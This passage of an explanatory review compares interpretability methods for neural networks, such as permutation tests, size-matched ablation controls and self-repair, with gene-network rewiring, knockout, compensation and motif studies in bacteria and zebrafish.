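GPT-6.1 Sol answered every question about the tiny networks correctly, before and after the permutation. But predictors based on the preserved statistics did no better than chance, so there was no known shortcut to rule out. The interface also didn't show which model had answered.

The photo classifiers came closest. Their weight statistics helped predict accuracy, at least for networks with a familiar activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input). But accuracy after a random column swap had a correlation of 0.975 with accuracy after the chosen permutation, so the effect was not specific to that permutation. When Kumar and Najan used the answers to individual images instead, a random swap typically reproduced only 13.8% of the changes. This effect was specific to the chosen permutation, but predictors using the preserved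 information were right on at most 22.0% of images, below the 22.9% for always guessing a network's most common answer.

They therefore deliberately built networks with a shortcut. In each one, a hidden unit's incoming weights show which of three answers it originally supports. A simple program that used this rule and the preserved statistics was right 94.8% of the time on the original networks. After the permutation, it kept giving the old answers, so it got most of the changed cases wrong.

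Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, gave the new answer 90.6% of the time and the old one 1.0% when the permutation changed the answer. A replication on new networks found 87.5% and 0%. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, gave the new answer 77.1% of the time and the old one 4.2%.

This is good evidence that both models' answers depended on the particular connections in these networks. It doesn't show that the models would avoid shortcuts in ordinary trained networks, which are larger and have no planted rule. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen did no better with the weights than without them, so the researchers have seen only their own program use the shortcut.

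### Random changes of the same size

Ablation needs a similar control, because damage can come from losing what a component computed or just from disturbing the network at a sensitive place. Gong and colleagues, for example, used matched sets of wrong heads to check that their method for finding backups didn't work equally well with any three heads. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) instead match the size of the disturbance within a single block.

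MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$ adds the change $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia compared this change with a shuffled version, which adds the same numbers to different dimensions of the stream. For example, if $\Delta$ is $(3, 0, -1)$, a shuffled version is $(0, -1, 3)$. Both vectors have the same length and enter the stream at the same place, but the shuffled one is no longer related to what the block computed.

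In the smallest MambaVision model, removing an attention block called L2B4 lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, the most of any block, but shuffled changes of the same size lowered it by 1.29 points on average. The ablation therefore shows mainly that the network is sensitive at this point. It reveals little about what L2B4 contributes, even though an ordinary ablation study would rank L2B4 as the most important block. Across all 12 blocks, real and shuffled changes differed by only 0.016 points on average.

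The test can detect a difference. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only classifier, removing a block did up to 4.2 points more damage than a shuffled change. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because removing MambaVision's blocks does little damage, which leaves less room for a difference. As a share of the total damage, the part that depended on a block's content was about as large in the smallest MambaVision as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier.

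The small MambaVision lost 20.6 points when all six of its attention blocks were removed together. It lost 4.2 points with shuffled changes to the same six blocks when each block had its own random order. This comparison isn't quite fair, because changes that point in similar directions add up in the residual stream, and separate shuffles destroy that alignment. When all the blocks in a stage of the network shared one order, the loss was 7.8 points. The remaining gap of almost 13 points is strong evidence that the content of these blocks matters, which removing L2B4 alone couldn't show.

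A single random control can also mislead. For the first block of Swin-T, the estimated contribution of the block's content was 1.65 points with one shuffle but only 0.32 when averaged over ten. Kousar and Zia suggest adding random controls to automated circuit searches like ACDC.

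## Rewiring gene networks, and how far the comparison holds

Biologists also run rewiring experiments, adding, deleting and redirecting connections between genes in living cells. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into messenger RNA (mRNA), which it then uses to make a protein. Some of these proteins regulate other genes by attaching to the promoter, a region of DNA in front of a gene, which makes the cell copy that gene more or less often. In a diagram of a gene regulatory network, an arrow from gene A to gene B means A's protein regulates B.

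### Adding links to a bacterium

Isalan, Lemerle and colleagues (2008), in *Evolvability and hierarchy in rewired bacterial gene networks*, added new links to the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*. They joined the promoter of one gene to the protein-coding part of another, so that whatever switches on the first gene also makes the cell produce the second gene's protein. For example, four proteins regulate the gene *csgD*, so joining its promoter to the gene for CRP, a protein that directly regulates about 400 genes, links all four to CRP's targets. The researchers designed 598 such constructs from 22 regulators. The bacteria survived with about 95% of them, and 84% had little or no effect on growth.

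The bacteria kept all their original genes and promoters, and each construct was added to these, usually on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. The high survival rate therefore shows that *E. coli* tolerates extra links, but not that it can do without the ones it has. *Effect of random and hub gene disruptions on environmental and mutational robustness* (Cooper, Morby and colleagues, 2006) found that disrupting hubs, which are genes with many connections, weakened the bacteria's resistance to environmental stress more than disrupting random genes did. Yet in the 2008 experiment, the bacteria readily tolerated new inputs to hubs such as CRP.

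A new construct also makes the cell produce more of the protein, which could affect growth regardless of the wiring. Isalan and colleagues checked this by producing the regulators at adjustable levels from a separate promoter. The amount of protein mainly explained the growth effects of only 7 of the 22 regulators.

Some new links helped the bacteria survive. After repeated heat shocks, nearly all the surviving bacteria carried the same construct, which joins the promoter of *rpoS* to the gene *ompR*. In a separate test of survival over a week, bacteria with this link in their chromosome rose from 50% to 92% of a mixed population. Bacteria that produced 430 times the usual amount of *ompR* mRNA without the new promoter had no advantage against heat, so the benefit came from the link.

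### Survival despite widespread changes

A bacterium can survive a new link even if the link changes the activity of most of its genes. In *The propagation of perturbations in rewired bacterial gene networks*, Baumstark, Hänzelmann and colleagues (2015) measured the activity of 3,891 genes in 85 strains of bacteria, each with one of these constructs. The number of genes whose activity changed ranged from none to 2,648, or about 70%. The strain with the most changes grew faster than the control.

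The size of the first change poorly predicted how far it would spread. Two constructs each raised the mRNA of a regulator called *fis* about 17-fold, but one changed the expression of 562 genes and the other of only one. Regulators with a larger number of direct targets caused larger changes on average, but that number explained only about 37% of the variation between regulators.

Most of the changes, however, fell into about 20 recurring patterns. In the largest pattern, about 25 constructs raised the activity of about 125 genes, many of them for ribosomes, which build proteins. Adding certain amino acids to the food of control bacteria reproduced the main features of this pattern. So rewiring had often pushed the cell into a state it can also reach in ordinary life. Patching a neural network may instead produce a state the network would never reach in normal use, as the work on unnatural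 signals showed.

### Replacing a lost regulator

Some experiments test what happens when a cell loses a regulator it needs. In *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes*, Shepherd, Pierce and Taylor (2023) studied the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which swims with whip-like flagella. They deleted FleQ, the master regulator of the flagellar genes, and placed the cells on soft agar, where bacteria that can't move use up the nearby food and starve.

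Earlier experiments had shown that bacteria without FleQ regain movement through NtrC, a related protein that normally regulates nitrogen use. Shepherd and colleagues deleted NtrC as well, then a third regulator.

| Regulators deleted | Populations that regained movement within six weeks | Average time | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FleQ | 100% of 22 | 4.2 days | NtrC |
| FleQ and NtrC | 9.4% of 160 | 18.7 days | PFLU1132 |
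| FleQ, NtrC and PFLU1132 | None of 192 | – | None |

PFLU1132 appeared as a replacement only after the loss of NtrC. But the mutation that activates PFLU1132 also restored movement in bacteria that still had NtrC, so NtrC had not been suppressing it. This replacement was less likely to evolve, probably because few mutations activate PFLU1132. Bacteria that used PFLU1132 also swam only about a third as far as those that used NtrC.

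*Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks* (Taylor and Rice, 2026) describes later work in which researchers increased production of other proteins in the same family. Six more of these proteins could then restore movement after further mutations. The cell therefore had other suitable regulators, even though all 192 populations had failed. Taylor and Rice think a replacement needs high activity, high production and a weak existing tendency to bind the new targets. Its overall similarity to FleQ did not predict whether it would take over.

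### Removing one interaction but keeping the protein

Deleting a gene removes all of its protein's interactions at once. Some mutations change only the surface where the protein touches a particular partner, so that interaction fails but the protein keeps its others. Biologists call such mutations edgetic, because they remove an edge from the network.

Ghadie and Xia (2019), in *Estimating dispensable content in the human interactome*, used them to estimate how many interactions between human proteins are dispensable, meaning that their loss has no measurable effect on fitness. In one set of proteins, they predicted that 5.1% of common mutations from healthy people were edgetic, compared with 18.6% of disease-causing mutations. They took from earlier work that 27% of new mutations of this kind are harmless, 53% mildly harmful and 20% severely harmful, and they assumed that the severe ones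 disable the whole protein. The share of edgetic mutations that are harmless is then

$$P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{edgetic}) = \frac{0.051 \times 0.27}{0.051 \times 0.27 + 0.186 \times 0.53} \approx 0.12.$$

Most edgetic mutations in this set disrupt a single interaction, so Ghadie and Xia conclude that about 12% of interactions are dispensable. The estimate was 18.5% for a second set of proteins and 6.4% from laboratory data. Ghadie and Xia put the upper limit at about 20%.

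The estimate covers physical contacts between proteins, not regulatory links between genes. It also depends on the assumption that common mutations in healthy people are harmless. An interaction with a backup would also count as dispensable, because the method is based on the loss of one interaction at a time.

### Compensation after a mutation

Whether disabling a gene has any visible effect can depend on how researchers disable it. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) studied *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene involved in forming blood vessels. Fish with a mutation that cuts the protein short had almost normal vessels and grew into fertile adults. The researchers also injected embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that blocks the gene's mRNA. This knockdown left the gene intact but lowered the amount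 of protein by about 80% and caused severe defects.

The morpholino might have been toxic. To check, Rossi and colleagues injected it into a mixed group in which about a quarter of the embryos had two mutant copies of the gene. Only three of the 32 embryos with damaged vessels had two mutant copies. If toxicity had caused the damage, these mutants should have had damaged vessels as often as the other embryos.

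Several *emilin* genes, whose proteins share an important part with Egfl7, were more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown embryos. Giving the knockdown embryos extra *emilin* mRNA prevented the circulatory defects in a significant proportion of them, which is good evidence that the *emilin* genes compensate for the mutation.

El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, found that the breakdown of faulty mRNA triggers the compensation. Cells destroy many mRNAs that contain a premature stop signal. In the cases studied, this increased the activity of genes with similar sequences. When the researchers blocked the breakdown, the compensation shrank or disappeared. When they injected unstable RNA into healthy embryos, related genes became more active even though the embryos had lost no protein. Supplying the missing mRNA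 to mutants should have reduced the response if the cells were reacting to a lack of protein, but it did not.

They also deleted the whole *egfl7* gene, which leaves no mRNA to break down.

| Change to *egfl7* | Activity of *emilin* genes | Blood vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation that produces faulty mRNA | Rises | Almost normal |
| Knockdown with a morpholino | No clear rise | Severe defects |
| Deletion of the whole gene | Rises less than after the mutation | Pronounced defects |

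*Phenotypic heterogeneity in human genetic diseases* (Sun, Wu and Liao, 2023) suggests a different explanation, that compensation may begin only when the loss of function passes a threshold, since it follows a total loss of the gene's function but not a partial one. But deleting the whole gene is a total loss, and it triggered less compensation than the mutation did.

Compensation also varies with the state of the cell. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports compensation among a family of related genes in young human nerve cells, but not in more mature ones.

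### Knockouts and ablations

The comparison with neural networks is more useful for designing experiments than for predicting their results. A knockout, which disables a gene completely, has the same logic as an ablation, and both measure a total effect. Both can also affect several unrelated functions, because a single gene or attention head can serve many purposes.

After an ablation, a frozen network runs the same function again with one signal changed, but a cell can change which genes it uses after a gene is disrupted, sometimes for the rest of its life. In the *egfl7* mutants, this compensation hid almost all the damage. A knockdown did not trigger it, so in that case a knockdown is the closer match to an ablation.

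The choice of replacement value also has no direct counterpart in cells. A protein can be completely absent, and cells often switch genes off in normal life, whereas setting a neuron to zero can send later components a strong false signal. Biologists do face a similar choice between methods, as the *egfl7* table shows, but their results differ because the methods leave different amounts of faulty mRNA behind.

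We can't infer how a transformer would respond to new links from *E. coli*'s tolerance of them. The added proteins were already part of the bacterium and had targets they could bind, but a new connection between two attention heads does nothing unless the first head writes in a direction that the second reads.

### Single interactions and edge cuts

An edgetic mutation is a good match for cutting an edge, because the component remains and can still affect everything else. The experimenter has more control in a neural network, because path patching can change an edge for a single input, whereas a mutation is always present and the cell may adjust to it. For a regulatory link, the closer equivalent would be a mutation in the DNA site where one protein binds to one promoter.

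The tiny circuits that automated searches find in language models may not conflict with Ghadie and Xia's upper limit of 20%, because a circuit has to perform only one task, while fitness depends on everything a body does over a lifetime. An edge outside the circuit for one task may be essential for another.

### Joint removal

The two fields agree most closely on joint removal. Geneticists call two losses synthetically lethal if an organism survives either one alone but dies from both. Conditional co-ablation, which looks for heads that matter more once others are gone, follows the same reasoning. The interaction term for a pair of components applies equally well to a pair of genes.

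*Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes a case where the damage was severe rather than fatal. Zebrafish with a mutation in the gene *bag3* develop healthy hearts and muscles, and they make much more of a related protein, Bag2. Knocking down Bag2 did no visible harm in ordinary fish but caused severe heart and muscle defects in the mutants.

Even when fish and neural networks both compensate for a lost part, the causes can differ. The mutant fish increased their supply of Bag2 after losing Bag3. A backup head in a frozen network can't change its weights, so any ability to take over must exist before the cut.

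Survival is also a coarse measure. Sun, Wu and Liao point out that many gene functions need a minimum amount of a protein, and that changing the amount has little visible effect above that level but a sharp effect near it. Two losses that are harmless separately could together push the amount below the minimum, even if their effects on it only add up. This can falsely suggest that each was a backup for the other, and counting a language model's wrong answers can mislead in the same way.

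### Compensation and self-repair

Self-repair in a transformer resembles genetic compensation only in that both make the damage smaller than expected. *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* describes the response to faulty mRNA as "active" buffering. The cell takes time to raise its production of other proteins, whereas a transformer repairs itself within one run, without changing its weights. The linear dose results suggest that much of this repair comes from components that already depended on the missing signal. Biological responses are often far from linear because of the thresholds that Sun, Wu and Liao describe.

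In both gene networks and language models, a helpful response to damage is poor evidence that the system monitors its own performance. The zebrafish cells respond to fragments of mRNA rather than to the loss of a function, and they do so even when the protein is present. In language models, copy suppression weakens after a cut without any mechanism for detecting damage.

### Recovery through further training

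The *Pseudomonas* experiments more closely resemble retraining. The bacteria needed new mutations to regain movement, just as a damaged network needs new weights to regain an ability that it can't repair within a run.

Networks can recover much of their performance this way, but often not all of it. When Shrestha and colleagues retrained a shortened Llama model, it regained much more of its performance on multiple-choice tests than on tasks where it had to write an answer.

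A network that recovers after retraining may have built a new route, as mutation did in the bacteria, rather than used a backup it already had. To find existing backups, an experimenter has to test the network before any weights change. Test scores also don't identify which components took over. In a closer copy of the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the experimenter would remove a component, retrain the network and identify the replacement. They would then remove both components from a fresh copy of the original network, retrain it, and see whether it develops a third route and how long that takes.

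The results could still differ from those in bacteria, because selection and training work differently. Mutations arise without regard to what the cell needs, and selection favours those that help. Gradient descent calculates a useful direction of change for every weight at once. Taylor and Rice's replacements needed some existing tendency to bind their new targets, but training can strengthen a weight that starts at zero, provided its input is active and changing the weight would affect the loss. A trained network may therefore have more ways to recover than a bacterium, although it can also settle on a poor solution.

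Selection also acts on survival and reproduction as a whole. In the laboratory, bacteria could regain movement by losing normal control of nitrogen use because the test did not strongly penalise the loss. Retraining a language model on one kind of task similarly risks weakening abilities that the training data leave out.

### Feedback in cells and transformers

Cells contain real feedback loops, which can preserve the effects of past events. *Regulation by transcription factors in bacteria* (Balleza, López-Bojorquez and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose. A high dose of a chemical switches these genes on, and one of them produces a protein that brings more of the chemical into the cell. Because daughter cells inherit the protein, the genes stay on even after the dose falls to a level too low to have switched them on. Two colonies with the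 same genes and surroundings can thus behave differently because of their past.

A transformer has no counterpart to this within a single run. An experimenter can open its loop completely by keeping the text fixed, but opening a loop in a cell without disturbing other processes is much harder.

Rewiring a loop can also have unexpected results. Some of Isalan and colleagues' constructs should have created direct positive feedback, which reinforces a change, and others direct negative feedback, which opposes it. But average activity, measured with a fluorescent protein, did not differ significantly between the two groups, so predictions based on the sign of the new loop would often have been wrong. The researchers suggest that other controls in the cell can counteract a direct loop, and that the many copies of each plasmid may create unplanned links.

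Bacterial gene networks have few loops that involve more than one gene. *Book Review*, a summary of Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, describes a network of 424 *E. coli* genes with 519 links. Forty genes regulate themselves, compared with about one in a random network, but there are almost no longer loops. The lack of longer loops makes the network more like the one-way graph of a transformer than a random network is. However, the count covers only direct regulation between genes. The lactose loop runs partly through a chemical that enters the cell, so it would not be counted.

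### Sparse graphs and shared motifs

Alon's evidence that gene networks have an orderly structure comes from motifs, small patterns of connections that occur far more often in these networks than in random ones. The best-known is the feed-forward loop, in which gene X regulates gene Y and both regulate gene Z. The *E. coli* network has 42 of these loops, while random networks have 1.7 on average. Such a loop can filter out brief signals or turn a steady signal into a pulse.

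Chris Olah, a co-author of the work on interference weights, argues in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) that motifs, or recurring patterns of connections, can simplify neural networks as they do gene networks. Gene networks are graphs of activation and repression, much as neural networks are graphs of excitation and inhibition. He says one motif can make circuits in the early layers of image classifiers up to 50 times simpler. In this motif, the network has many versions of the same detector, such as one for each angle of a line, so a single description covers them all.

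Olah also sees the same motif in gene networks and neural networks. In a genetic toggle switch, two genes repress each other and each supports its own activity, so one stays on and the other off. An image classifier has units for dog heads facing left and units for dog heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other from one layer to the next, like a toggle switch spread out over time. The likeness is limited because the classifier's version runs for a fixed number of layers, whereas the genetic switch can hold its state for as long as the cell keeps it running.

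He presents the whole comparison as speculative and cautions that many standard methods for finding motifs assume a very sparse graph, while neural networks are dense by default. The *E. coli* network has about 1.2 links per gene. GPT-2 small has about 72 possible connections per component, because the residual stream lets each component reach every later one. Any three attention heads in different layers form a feed-forward loop, which makes 380,160 such loops among the heads alone. An untrained copy of the model has the same number, so counting them reveals nothing about what the model has learned.

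A researcher could count motifs only among the strongest connections, or in a model trained to have few nonzero weights, but the result would depend on the cut-off or the training method. The random networks used for comparison would also have to keep the order of the layers, since ordinary double-edge swaps could create connections from later layers to earlier ones.

The links also differ. A regulatory link usually has a sign, because a protein either activates or represses its target. Balleza and colleagues describe exceptions, such as a protein that activates a gene at low concentrations and represses it at high ones. In a transformer, such mixed effects are the norm. A connection carries a vector that can raise some logits and lower others, and its effect can reverse from one input to the next, so a single plus or minus sign would leave out most of what the connection does.

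### Are evolved circuits understandable?

A broader argument is that systems nobody designed can still be understandable. *Book Review* cites Alon's book as a major reason its writer stopped thinking that there was no reason for organisms or deep neural networks to contain structure that people could follow. Evolution makes random changes, but a cell has to work reliably despite constant molecular noise, and often only a few designs can do that.

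One example is a receptor that passes a signal into the cell by activating a molecule. The number of receptors varies by chance, which would distort the signal. In some cells, the same receptor both activates and deactivates the molecule, which looks wasteful. Let $R$ be the number of receptors, $x$ the active share of the molecule, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ the rates of activation and deactivation. When the two processes balance,

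$$k_1 R\,(1-x) = k_2 R\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{k_1}{k_1+k_2}.$$

The number of receptors cancels out, so an experimenter who removed half of them would eventually see the same signal. The design itself makes the output robust, without any backup taking over.

The results from gene networks are a good reason to look for simple structure in neural networks, but weak evidence that it exists. Cells need to tolerate noise that most trained networks never face during a run. Training rewards good predictions and can leave millions of interference weights in place if they do little harm. The most readable circuits so far come from models that researchers trained to have few weights.

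Even in biology, a wiring diagram can be a poor guide to behaviour. *Engineering prokaryotic gene circuits* describes a set of artificial gene circuits that could behave very differently despite having the same wiring, or behave alike with different wiring. Isalan and colleagues concluded from their rewired bacteria that breaking a network into small motifs may be useful only in some cases.

### Looking for gene networks inside a transformer

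The comparison can be tested directly in single-cell foundation models, which are transformers that learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells and treat genes much as a language model treats words. Strong attention from one gene to another may mean the model has learned that one regulates the other, so researchers have tried to infer gene regulatory networks from attention patterns.

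Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this idea in two such models, scGPT and Geneformer. Attention patterns in early layers reflected which proteins touch each other, and those in late layers reflected which genes regulate others. But adding attention scores to simple facts about each individual gene, such as how much its activity varies, did not improve predictions of which genes would respond when an experimenter changed the activity of another gene. The simple facts alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.70 for attention.

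Kendiukhov also removed the attention heads that best matched known regulation. Removing up to 50 of these from Geneformer's 324 heads did not make its predictions of such responses significantly worse, whereas removing 20 random heads did. The selected heads were still active, since removing them changed the model's output more than removing random ones did. They seem to carry information about regulation that the model doesn't need for this task. Probes of language models have a similar limitation, because they can show that a model carries information but not that it uses it.

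The result shows that a strong connection inside a model need not correspond to a causal link between the genes it represents, even when the model deals only with gene activity. These models may still have learned something about gene regulation, since that knowledge could lie outside the attention patterns or be spread across many components. When Kendiukhov analysed cells in similar states separately, attention also recovered known regulatory links better, by a factor of up to 1.85.
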